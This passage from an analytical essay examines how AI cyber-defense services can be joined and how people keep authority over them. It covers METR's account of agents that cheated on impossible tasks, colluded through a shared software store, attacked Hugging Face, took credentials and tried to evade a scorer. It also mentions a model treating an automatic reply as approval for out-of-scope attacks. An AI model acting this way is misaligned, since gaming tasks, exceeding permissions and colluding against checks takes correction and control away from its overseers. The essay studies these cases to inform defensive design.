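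They could keep the joint score and subtract points for unauthorized actions. The average unauthorized action stops 0.8 attacks, so a penalty of 1 point would be enough if auditors caught every case. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to be more than 1.6 points. The two services would also score better if their unauthorized actions became harder to notice, and they could improve at this together.

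Scoring each defense separately doesn't give complete protection. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, just by observing the market. Each program pursued its own profit but kept learning as it competed. A utility could get a similar result if its defenses keep learning from one another's behavior after it connects them. Turning off learning before connecting the defenses would prevent this, but they would adapt more slowly to new attacks.

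Services can also be alike before anyone connects them. Tomašev and colleagues say AI agents have an advantage in that they can be copies of one model, which reduces conflict within the group. This is a disadvantage when the group's members are supposed to check each other.

### The Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence about agents that combine without permission. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to study a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

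OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, and each agent was supposed to work in isolation. The exercises' creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken in the required way. Some agents with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents came to use the store as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

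The agents' main purpose was to get credit for the impossible tasks. They found a universal way to cheat within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026). But they believed that an automatic scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how this scorer worked. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the scorer, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't running any such check.

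Coordinators emerged even though nobody had designed a central planner. One agent took over the notes of an earlier agent that had less of its budget left, and it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents developed rules about who could change shared files and who could stop a risky step. Some ran experiments that risked their own scores to get information for the others. But they also overwrote each other's work and confused one another's identities.

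The group had several properties of a general agent even though its members had bounded tasks and budgets. It acquired new resources, including login credentials for Hugging Face. It also persisted, because the messages remained when individual agents stopped. A time limit on each service therefore protects less if a service can leave its unfinished plans for another. The group's goal was still narrow, and nothing in METR's account suggests that it sought power for some distant purpose.

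The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the description of how well the agents cooperated. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too many records to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyze the records. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR warns that their summaries may exaggerate the coordination.

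### Would varied services have joined?

Drexler claims that collusion between advanced AI systems is fragile. He says it is easier when there are few participants, the scheme can succeed even if some refuse, the participants are alike, they act repeatedly where the others can see them, and all of them know this. He was discussing systems that answer questions, but the list also applies to agents that act. In the Hugging Face incident, every condition except the first was largely present. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal OpenAI model, they had similar tasks, and they could see what the others were doing on the message board. The attack didn't need the agents that stayed out.

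The incident is therefore strong evidence against relying on separation alone when the agents are copies of one another, but much weaker evidence about services that designers have deliberately made different. The remaining 5% or so of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a different model didn't always keep an agent from joining. But both models came from the same company, and one researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training. We also can't tell from the 5% figure whether Sol was less willing to join, because that depends on how many Sol agents found the messages.

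The large number of agents didn't prevent collusion, which suggests that Drexler's first condition matters less than the others. A utility could make collusion harder by requiring five services to approve a dangerous action, so that one refusal would stop it. Suppose each service is a copy of one model and has a 90% chance of going along with a bad plan, roughly the rate at which the message board's established users joined the attack. Even if the five copies decide independently, all of them go along 59% of the time. If different training and opposed tasks reduce each service's chance to 30%, all five go along only 0.2% of the time. The 30% is a guess, and nobody has rerun the incident with varied services to measure the real figure.

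Variety has drawbacks too. The utility would have to buy and maintain models from several developers, and some would be worse than the best one available. It would also have to look for shared channels that are easy to overlook, as the software store was. For example, the log that each short-lived planner passes to the next could carry instructions as well as facts. The utility could limit the log to fixed fields for the time, account, action and result. That would leave little room for hidden plans, but the staff would lose the written explanations that help them understand what the planner did.

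## How integrated defenses now in use are built

The water utility is invented, but several organizations have already joined specialized systems in similar ways. The US military is trying to connect all its forces, companies use AI agents to investigate computer break-ins, and a government competition had programs find and repair software flaws without human help. This section compares these three cases with the six properties of a general agent to see whether joining systems has in practice given software more power to act.

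### The military's plan

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the US Defense Department's plan to connect its forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. In *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes CJADC2 as a concept rather than a system. The plan addresses a problem similar to the utility's. Data reaches an operations center on several separate screens, and analysts copy it by hand from one system into another, which the department calls the "swivel chair" approach.

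In October 2024 the department finished a list of 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform. Some, such as tracking targets across domains, contribute to a shared picture. Others are for planning, including generating courses of action and selecting the best ones. Still others are for directing forces, including managing authorities such as the rules of engagement. The plan therefore includes both a shared picture and something like a unified planner, although the list doesn't specify whether a person or a program selects the course of action.

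The military had joined much less than this when GAO finished its audit. Regional headquarters were building largely separate systems, and several couldn't explain how their projects fit the concept. Officials told GAO that the department would not have a single data store. Secrecy rules also keep data separate, as do missing agreements between allies. If Australia and Japan have no data-sharing agreement with each other, the United States can't put both on one network, even if it has agreements with each. Progress since then has been uneven. ExecutiveGov reports that a later GAO audit found no full schedule or total cost estimate for the Army's next command network.

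### Maven

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is the most developed part of this effort. It grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the version at the headquarters for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) cites an official's estimate that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

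Maven performs several jobs on one screen. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in live video, and people check the marks. When a user selects a target, a separate program proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, taking into account time, distance and fuel. In the department's public demonstrations, the user chooses among these options, orders the strike and watches the result. Unlike the image-recognition models, which only describe the situation, the ranking program recommends an action.

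Language models add some ability to infer intent. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the government's mapping agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible responses. His description is general and includes no measure of how often the models are right. Deception would matter here as much as it does at the utility, since armies have long moved troops to mislead observers.

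The published results are about speed. CSIS states that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, about ten times what was possible before. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports officials' figure of more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. In an earlier exercise, a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. None of these figures shows how many targets were correct, and most come from people who run or supply the system.

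Speed also affects how much authority people keep. GAO reports that one Army corps processed 55 targets a day during an operation, and that its officials thought better AI might raise this to 5,000. A team of 20 people working 12 hours each would have 240 hours of work to divide among the day's targets. That is more than four hours per target at 55 a day, but less than three minutes at 5,000. Even if every strike still needed a person's order, the software would determine much more of what happened.

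The department has made Maven permanent. In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave it its own budget line and called AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of CJADC2. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes a former senior defense official who called a platform for awareness and information and one for command and control "two fundamentally different things". The official thought Maven could in theory move from proposing targets for human review to "doing targeting off of it". The Pentagon declined to comment on whether Maven would become the center of CJADC2.

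One limit on that authority came from Anthropic, the AI company whose models first powered Maven's language tools. Its terms restricted the models' use in fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove these terms and allow "any lawful use", and that Anthropic refused. According to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026), the Pentagon has since replaced Anthropic with OpenAI. The dispute shows that a limit in a contract lasts only as long as the customer accepts it, but it is not evidence that Maven strikes anything without an order.

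Maven can gain new tools quickly, but people appear to add them. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* relies on a single interview with an official at the military's transport headquarters. Specialists there built about 33 applications inside Maven in the first two weeks of the war, and about half are still in use. One summarizes a day of aircraft and cargo movements in 15 seconds, which used to take four or five people hours. The article also mentions a Palantir product that coordinates and retrains AI agents, but it doesn't explain who or what decides when to retrain them. If the software decides, Maven has a little of the sixth property, the ability to extend its own means.

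Maven has persistence because it tracks targets indefinitely, even though a single strike may take minutes. Commanders set its goals, which can be as open-ended as fighting a war. Maven is mainly a tool for attack, but it is relevant to defense because it joins many domains under one user, and the same arrangement could direct countermeasures against an intruder.

### Security operations centers

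A security operations center is the team that watches an organization's networks for intrusions and responds to them. At the utility, it would receive reports from all four defenses. AI agents in such a center can collect records, work out what happened, and recommend or carry out a response.

Microsoft's system, which Freitas and Gharib evaluated, is at the cautious end. It does more to reconstruct events than to infer an intruder's ultimate goal. It may search and raise alerts without approval, but someone else decides how to respond. Each investigation ends, although the center operates continuously.

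An agent needs more authority to contain an intrusion, because it has to lock an account or disconnect a computer. Independent measurements of how often agents lock or disconnect the wrong thing are hard to find, and detection figures are a poor substitute. Customers rejected about a fifth of the Microsoft alerts they graded, so locking an account for every alert would have been wrong about that often.

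Whether 80% accuracy is good enough depends on the action. It means four correct locks for every wrong one, so locking is worthwhile if a correct lock does more than a quarter as much good as a wrong one does harm. Locking an ordinary office account easily passes this test because staff can unlock it in a few minutes. Disconnecting the pump controls may not, because one false alarm could interrupt the town's water. A company can therefore let agents lock office accounts immediately but require a person's approval for anything that affects the plant.

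It could also allow automatic containment only when the agent is very confident. This works only if stated confidence tracks accuracy. The small models that Canale trained output a confidence of 90% for every answer, so all of their answers would have passed a threshold of 85%.

The main argument for automatic containment is that it avoids delay. The Co-op restricted a stolen account within minutes of its first misuse. A rule written in advance could act that quickly, but so could a person who happened to be on shift. Restricting the account made sense whether the attackers wanted money or data, so the decision didn't depend on knowing which.

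The time agents save is also easy to overstate. Suppose a center gets 100 alerts a day, and an analyst needs 30 minutes to investigate each, or 50 hours in total. If an agent investigates them instead and the analyst spends five minutes checking each result, the center saves 83% of that time, provided all the results are right. If 20 are wrong and the analyst has to redo them, the work takes 18.3 hours and the saving falls to 63%. The analyst also has to recognize the wrong results in five minutes, which is hard. If busy analysts skip the check, the agent can dismiss a real attack without any human review.

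### Programs that repair software

The U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in the open-source software that hospitals and other essential services rely on. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that finished second, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction. The seven finalists' systems therefore worked alone for about 143 hours in the final.

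Each system has specialized tools and something to coordinate them. Some tools fuzz the program, running it on huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash. Language models read the code, suggest where a flaw might be and write inputs to trigger it. Other agents then write a repair, or patch, and test whether the program still builds, the crash is gone and, usually, the project's own tests still pass.

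*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the different ways the teams joined these tools. Shellphish, a university team, built a platform that starts any of 53 components when needed and passes messages between them. Team Atlanta, which won, ran several bug-finding programs that shared promising inputs, along with eight patching agents of different designs. Trail of Bits split the work into fixed steps and used language models only where older tools fell short. Theori, which came third, gave its language models the most freedom.

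DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results for all the teams together.

| | Official result |
|---|---|
| Flaws the organizers planted | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 (68% of all 63, or 80% of those found) |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 18 |
| Patches for real flaws | 11 |
| Average time to submit a patch | 45 minutes |

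Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched, so even the basic totals depend on how one counts. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models, or $945,000 across all seven teams. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, they spent about $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. DARPA advertises an average of $152 per task, but this counts every successful submission, including a crash report or a judgment on somebody else's report. Dividing the $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. This overstates the cost of a patch, since the seven teams often worked on the same flaw and also found real ones, but it is closer to what a buyer would want to know.

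Joining the tools seems to have helped. In laboratory tests, Zhang and colleagues found that fuzzing alone could detect 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Six of the seven competing systems found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, probably because their language models could reason about complicated inputs. But nobody has removed the tools one at a time to measure what each contributed. Several of the study's researchers had also built competing systems, including the winner.

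Keeping the coordinator running mattered more than improving it. Two teams' systems stalled after encountering a program whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another system halted when the single computer that did its scheduling ran out of memory. A utility with one central planner would have the same weakness, and an attacker could try to cause the failure.

The limits on each task also prevented some repairs. Team Atlanta allowed 30 minutes for each flaw so that its system could handle dozens at once. In one case, building the program took most of that time, and the system failed to repair a flaw that one of its own agents could repair in the laboratory. A more flexible time limit would have solved this without giving the system an open-ended goal.

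Many patches passed the automatic tests but were wrong. When Zhang and colleagues ran a general coding agent on the planted flaws, experts rejected 20 of the 53 patches that had passed. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. One patch to an image library produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. The two highest-scoring teams did better, but 16% and 21% of their patches were wrong.

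The systems in the competition had full authority to choose and submit patches, but they couldn't install them in software that anyone was using, so a wrong patch only lowered a score. In a follow-up that ended in March 2026, the finalists found another 83 flaws, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA tracked how they dealt with each project's maintainers, who could still refuse a patch, as a utility's engineers could.

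The systems never inferred anybody's intent. A repaired flaw is useless to both a thief and a saboteur, so this defense avoids premise 3 in much the same way as the checks and physical limits discussed earlier. The competition shows that software can direct many tools on its own towards a bounded goal. But nobody was attacking the systems while they worked, and most of the planted flaws imitated known ones, so we can't tell from the competition whether such a goal is enough against an opponent who adapts.

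### Better information or more authority

| | Maven and CJADC2 | Agents in a security center | AI Cyber Challenge systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Intelligence, logistics and strikes in all military domains | Many security products | Finding and repairing flaws in two programming languages |
| Goal | Set by commanders, possibly open-ended | Usually one incident | Points for listed projects |
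| Planning horizon | From one strike to a campaign; the software's own horizon is not public | One investigation | At most 143 hours |
| Authority to act | Marks and ranks targets; people order strikes in public demonstrations | Searches and alerts; containment where the company allows it | Complete inside the competition, none over software in use |
| Persistence | Continuous tracking | Logs last; agents' memory varies by product | Ends with the final |
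| New means | People add tools within days; self-extension is unclear | Depends on the permissions it receives | Writes its own test programs within a fixed budget |
| Intent inference | Helps analysts | Mostly reconstructs events | None |
| Who selects the response | The user, from ranked options | Staff, a playbook or the agent | The software |

The competition offers the clearest comparison because seven systems with very different designs had the same authority. Theori's language models had much more freedom than Trail of Bits' to decide how to work, but the rules allowed both systems to do the same things with their results. The organizers set what the systems were allowed to do separately from how their parts were joined. A security center can also do this by giving an agent access to every log in the company but permission to lock only one kind of account.

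Maven is a harder case because integration has shortened the path from information to action. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that identifying a target, choosing a response and acting on it used to take eight or nine systems and now happen in one. Transfers between the older systems took time, but each one also gave somebody a chance to notice a mistake. Without them, fewer people handle the software's recommendation before a strike, even though the software has been given no new permission.

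Public documents don't show how far this has gone. Demonstrations show a user giving the order, but not every permission in a classified system or what happens under pressure. Companies also have good reason to keep their containment rules secret, since an intruder could plan around them. For Maven, the most useful missing figures are how often commanders reject or change the top-ranked option and how long they spend reviewing it. If they accept it 99 times in 100 after a few seconds, either the ranking is extremely good or the approval has become a formality, and the strike count alone doesn't show which.

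## Whether humans can direct a defense at machine speed

A commander who approves Maven's top-ranked option after a few seconds has less control over the strike than the approval suggests. The manager of the water utility would have the same problem if she had to approve a countermove every few seconds. Under Premise 5, humans are too slow to direct a joined defense themselves, but directing includes several jobs, and people can do some of them months before an attack.

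### Four forms of authority

These jobs differ mainly in what happens when the human does nothing. Suppose the defense proposes locking the contractor's account at two in the morning, while the manager is asleep.

| Form of authority | If the manager does nothing | Work during the attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The account stays open | One decision per action | The attack moves faster than the decisions |
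| Supervising with a veto | The software locks the account after a short delay | Watching, and objecting in time | People stop watching |
| Granting a mandate in advance | The software locks the account at once, within set limits | None | The limits may not fit the attack |
| Reviewing afterwards | The lock is already in place | None | Any harm has already happened |

A utility can combine mandates, vetoes and approvals. Its software might lock office accounts under a mandate, give the plant's operator two minutes to veto a change to a pump, and wait for approval before it shuts anything down.

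A veto is riskier than it looks because silence counts as consent. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automatic reply as approval for an attack outside its scope, and a veto would make the same mistake part of the rules. A veto is acceptable for actions that a mandate already permits, because it only gives the manager an extra chance to stop them. Without a mandate, it would let the software take actions nobody has approved whenever the manager is busy with something else.

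### Drexler's case for keeping strategy

Drexler expects the need for speed to lead people to delegate tactical decisions to AI, but not strategic ones. He argues that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, so people would gain little by letting it choose for them.

He adds that the system needn't rank those options on a single scale. It can instead discard an option only when another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose response A would cost the utility £2,000 in lost work and leave a 4% chance of an outage, B would cost £5,000 and leave a 1% chance, and C would cost £6,000 and leave a 3% chance. B is better than C on both counts, so the system discards C. The choice between A and B depends on how bad an outage would be, which the manager decides.

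Drexler's most useful point for defense is that a slow decision can authorize a fast response. American nuclear strategy took decades to plan and revise, yet it provides for immediate counterstrikes. The example shows that deliberation and speed are compatible, but not that the plan would work, because nobody has ever had to carry out those counterstrikes.

He expects that surprises will rarely require a new strategy at superhuman speed, especially if leaders have had excellent advice beforehand. If one does, a leader could scan a menu of good options and choose quickly by instinct, or the approved strategy could allow "great flexibility under extraordinary circumstances". In defense, allowing that flexibility would be a large concession, because an attacker can often create extraordinary circumstances, and software with great flexibility in them is close to a planner with an open-ended goal.

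Drexler also predicts that senior people will want to keep their authority, because handing over increasingly high-level decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits unless they were highly confident that the AI shared their preferences. He thinks they will keep that authority unless somebody more powerful removes them.

### People who add nothing

Ngo disagreed in *Comments on CAIS*. He expected companies to take people out of the process because that would be more efficient. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep one. Narrow systems would then merge into a single system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal like maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats, so the two differ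 mostly over how likely it is.

Whether a person improves the decisions depends on whether the company counts errors or measures the harm they do. Suppose the utility's planner makes 100 recommendations, of which 95 are right. The manager changes ten of them, correcting three errors and spoiling seven good recommendations. Only 91 decisions are now right, so she seems to make things worse. But if spoiling a good recommendation loses an hour of work and each corrected error would have lost five, she loses seven hours and saves fifteen. She helps whenever the average error she corrects would have done more than 7/3, or about 2.3, times as much harm as spoiling a good recommendation.

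As the planner improves, the manager will find fewer errors to correct, and at some point the calculation will come out in favor of removing her. Ngo's argument is convincing for decisions like these, where everyone agrees what counts as success. It is less convincing for deciding what should count as success, such as how much lost work the utility should accept to avoid an outage. A record of past errors can't show that the manager adds nothing there, because the standard she sets determines what counts as an error.

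A company could still remove her from both jobs, either because it doesn't notice the difference or because a salary is easier to measure than good judgment about goals. A utility with a legal duty to supply water and no direct competitors is under less pressure to do this than an online retailer. Drexler predicts that senior people will protect their authority, but at the retailer they might want to and still fail, because a rival run with fewer of them could take its customers.

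The behavior of attackers gives Drexler some support. Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points. The attackers presumably had some reason other than AI safety for keeping people involved. They may have wanted to control the important choices themselves, as Drexler would predict. Or they may not have trusted the model to make those choices, in which case they would let a better model make them.

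### How long a person takes

Suppose one analyst at the utility approves every response and takes six minutes per case on average, which allows ten cases an hour. Even if only eight cases arrive an hour, some will have to wait, because alerts come in bunches and some cases take much longer than others. None would wait if the cases arrived at even intervals and each took exactly six minutes.

The simplest model of such a queue assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently, that review times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution), and that the analyst takes cases in order. If she can handle *m* cases an hour and *a* arrive, the average time from alert to decision is 1/(*m* − *a*) hours. If she can handle ten an hour and eight arrive, that is 1/(10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes. With 9.5 arrivals an hour, it is 1/(10 − 9.5) hours, or two hours. With ten or more, the backlog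 keeps growing.

Much of this delay is easy to remove. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, adding a second analyst to the same queue cuts the average delay from two hours to under eight minutes. If only one case an hour is urgent and a single analyst drops everything else for it, urgent cases take 6.7 minutes on average, however many routine ones are waiting. But somebody has to decide which cases are urgent, and an intruder will try to look routine. An intruder could also set off 30 false urgent alarms, which would take one analyst three hours to clear. No arrangement of the queue shortens the review itself, which takes six minutes.

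### How fast intruders move

Security companies measure attackers' speed from incidents they investigate or see on customers' systems. The most common measure is breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move to another machine after first gaining access. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives figures for break-ins by criminals, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) gives figures from the security company ReliaQuest. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers investigations by Google's Mandiant and also reports dwell time, which is how long intruders stay inside before anyone detects them.

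| Measure, 2025 | Measured by | Typical | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | CrowdStrike | 29 minutes (average) | 27 seconds |
| Breakout | ReliaQuest | 34 minutes (average) | 4 minutes |
| First access to data theft | ReliaQuest | Not given | 6 minutes |
| Dwell time, all intrusions | Mandiant | 14 days (median) | Not given |
| Dwell time, espionage | Mandiant | 122 days (median) | Not given |

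If the software detects an intruder promptly, two analysts who decide in eight minutes have a reasonable chance of deciding before the average breakout, at 29 minutes. A single analyst who receives eight cases an hour does much worse. In the queue model, the share of cases that take longer than *t* hours is e^(−(*m* − *a*)*t*), so 38% of her decisions come after 29 minutes. The 27-second breakout was too fast for any analyst to finish reading the alert.

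Attacks have become faster since 2025. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike estimates a human attacker issues dozens of commands an hour and an AI agent about 1,500. The agent's rate is about one command every 2.4 seconds, or 150 during a six-minute review. At an Argentine healthcare organization, an agent changed its approach 29 seconds after the defenses blocked it. In July 2026, another agent took 12 minutes and 42 seconds to complete an attack on a decoy system run by Amazon.

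Even if only one command in ten needed its own response, an agent working at that rate would keep 15 analysts fully occupied, so Premise 5 is right about directing a defense command by command. But a defender rarely has to answer each command separately. Locking an account, for example, stops every later command that depends on it, so one broad response in the first few minutes can do more than hundreds of narrow ones later.

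Mandiant's 22-second figure is a poor guide to how much time a defender has. When one criminal group breaks in and passes its access to another, the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the investigations. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the figure mainly reflects an arrangement between criminals rather than how soon the damage follows.

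Defenders lose a lot of time for reasons that have little to do with approving actions. In September 2026, AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer organization. Columbus reports that the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and nine more hours to contain it. During the 19 hours, the team developed a containment plan and its volunteers had to assemble in person. Writing the plan in advance might have saved most of a day, whereas instant approval of actions would have saved little time.

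ReliaQuest, which sells AI agents for cyber defense, reports an average containment time of four minutes with agents, compared with 16 hours by hand. These times don't show how often the agents contained the wrong thing. They also don't separate the benefit of having agents choose a response from the benefit of carrying it out immediately. A rule written in advance would also act immediately, and for some attacks that speed may be most of the benefit.

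Limiting access can also give defenders more time. In its annual security report, Microsoft warns that AI has cut parts of an attack from days to minutes (reported in Coker, 2026). But it traced most of what its own testers exploit to people having "too much standing access, too loosely enforced", a problem that has nothing to do with AI. An intruder who steals an account that can't reach the pumps has to find another route, however fast his software is.

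### Watching a machine that is usually right

If approving each action is too slow, the utility could let the software act while a person watches and intervenes. The best-documented failure of this arrangement involves Patriot, a US Army system that detects, tracks and shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 (CNAS, 2017). The U.S. Army Research Laboratory found that 18% of Patriot's engagements were friendly fire. According to MIT Technology Review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, credited Patriot with shooting down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. Counting the ninth, the two aircraft would be 18% of eleven targets, so the rate is alarming but rests on very few events.

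Patriot's computer misclassified the descending Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew fired in self-defense. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had probably lost power. FlightGlobal reports that the British inquiry blamed the criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the crew's training. The criteria were generic, and the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter given the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

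So people were present and could have held their fire, but their training and procedures discouraged it. The Defense Science Board found that "operators were trained to trust the system's software", and that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq didn't launch. According to SpaceNews, the board wanted troops to have a greater role in choosing targets. The board also blamed a failure to combine data from Patriot's radar with data from other sensors, so the accidents support premise 2 as well. Combining the data better might have saved the aircraft without giving the software more authority.

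This over-reliance is called automation bias. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the Army laboratory's team found it among the Patriot crews but avoided putting too much of the blame on them, because people are bad at monitoring reliable machines. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* similarly considers causes in the technical design and the organization as well as in the user.

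Watching is hard because bad recommendations are rare. Suppose the utility's software makes one bad recommendation in 500, and an analyst reviews 60 a shift. She will meet a bad one about every eight shifts. If she accepts everything without reading it, she will still be right 99.8% of the time and look faster than her careful colleagues. The utility could measure whether she is checking by planting two wrong recommendations in each shift. If she catches five of the 20 planted over ten shifts, she is stopping about a quarter of errors like those.

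Experiments suggest that experience affects how much people rely on AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn had people in nine countries identify objects with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, those who knew least tended to distrust it, and those who knew most were better balanced. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy at West Point had better calibrated views of AI than the public and were less prone to automation bias. That is encouraging for a utility that can train its staff. But the paper warns that senior leaders can also create risks by making poor decisions about how their organization uses military AI. The Patriot crews didn't choose the classification criteria or the procedure that told them to fire quickly.

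### Rules set before the attack

Aegis, a US Navy system that connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles, shows how a mandate can work at machine speed. The crew may have less than a minute to respond to a missile that skims the sea. Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders therefore write rules in advance about which objects count as threats, based on properties like speed, altitude and direction. The rules also set whether the ship may fire at those objects without a further order. In its most automatic mode, Aegis fires at anything that meets the rules, and the crew can stop it with a switch. The commander decides when to turn this mode on and against what, even though nobody approves each shot.

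Requiring a human decision would not always be safer. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's records showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, and the captain gave the order to fire. A written rule that checked the recorded altitude might have prevented the attack.

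Aegis can also identify threats more easily than the utility can. Few harmless objects fly at a warship just above the water at the speed of a missile, whereas a contractor with a new phone looks much like an intruder with a stolen password. A defense that acts on accounts will be wrong more often, so its mandate should permit only actions that do little harm when they are wrong.

Stock exchanges have mandates of this gentler kind. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, while trading programs acted faster than people could follow. According to the regulators' joint report, an automatic safeguard paused the main futures contract for five seconds, after which its price steadied and began to recover. Regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares. If a share stays at the edge of a permitted price range for 15 seconds,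 trading in it stops for five minutes. Nobody has to know whether an error, a panic or a fraud moved the price, just as nobody has to know the cause of the contractor's behavior before the account is locked.

Pauses that are sensible individually can still cause harm when there are many of them. On 24 August 2015, the new rule paused trading almost 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds that held the paused shares. At the utility, locking 300 accounts in one night could leave nobody able to run the plant, even though locking one is only a nuisance. The mandate therefore has to limit the total number of locks as well as the reasons for each one.

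ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberthreats* (2026) summarizes similar advice for computer networks, which is to let software automatically isolate compromised machines, block malicious traffic and revoke suspicious access within thresholds that leaders have approved. Booz Allen, a consultancy, sells security services and has an interest in automation, but its advice separates the two levels of decision as Drexler suggested.

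A mandate can also make each action temporary. Suppose the software may lock an account for 30 minutes, after which the lock ends unless a person extends it. An innocent contractor would be locked out for half an hour at most. But with one analyst and eight cases an hour, e^(−2 × 0.5), or 37%, of locks would end before she decided on them, and an intruder might regain any of those accounts. If locks last two hours, the share falls to e^(−4), or about 2%, but the contractor may be locked out for longer. The utility has to consider its staffing when it chooses the duration.

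A defense that uses temporary locks must account for an attacker who floods the human review queue and waits for the locks to expire. Each lock could end in a weaker restriction instead of full access, such as requiring a contractor to answer a call on the number in his contract. Letting the software extend its own locks when nobody responds would make every temporary lock permanent on the busiest nights, when people are least able to notice.

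Whether an action is reversible also depends on what else is happening. The utility can unlock an operator's account in seconds, but if the lock stopped him from closing a valve during a burst main, unlocking the account won't undo the flood. The mandate should therefore exempt a few accounts that people may need in an emergency and protect those accounts in other ways, such as by requiring a second person's approval.

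### What no mandate foresees

The most serious objection to mandates is that nobody can foresee every attack. Eventually one will occur that the mandate doesn't cover, and the software will have to decide what the people who wrote it would have wanted. A critic might argue that the limits therefore fail in the hardest cases, when they are needed, and that the utility has a general agent in a crisis.

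Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts, which can't cover every contingency. In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart called the right to decide what a contract leaves open the residual right of control, and argued that it belongs to whoever owns the assets. Similarly, when a mandate leaves a decision open, the software need not be what makes it. The managers can write that anything the mandate doesn't permit is forbidden until a person on call decides.

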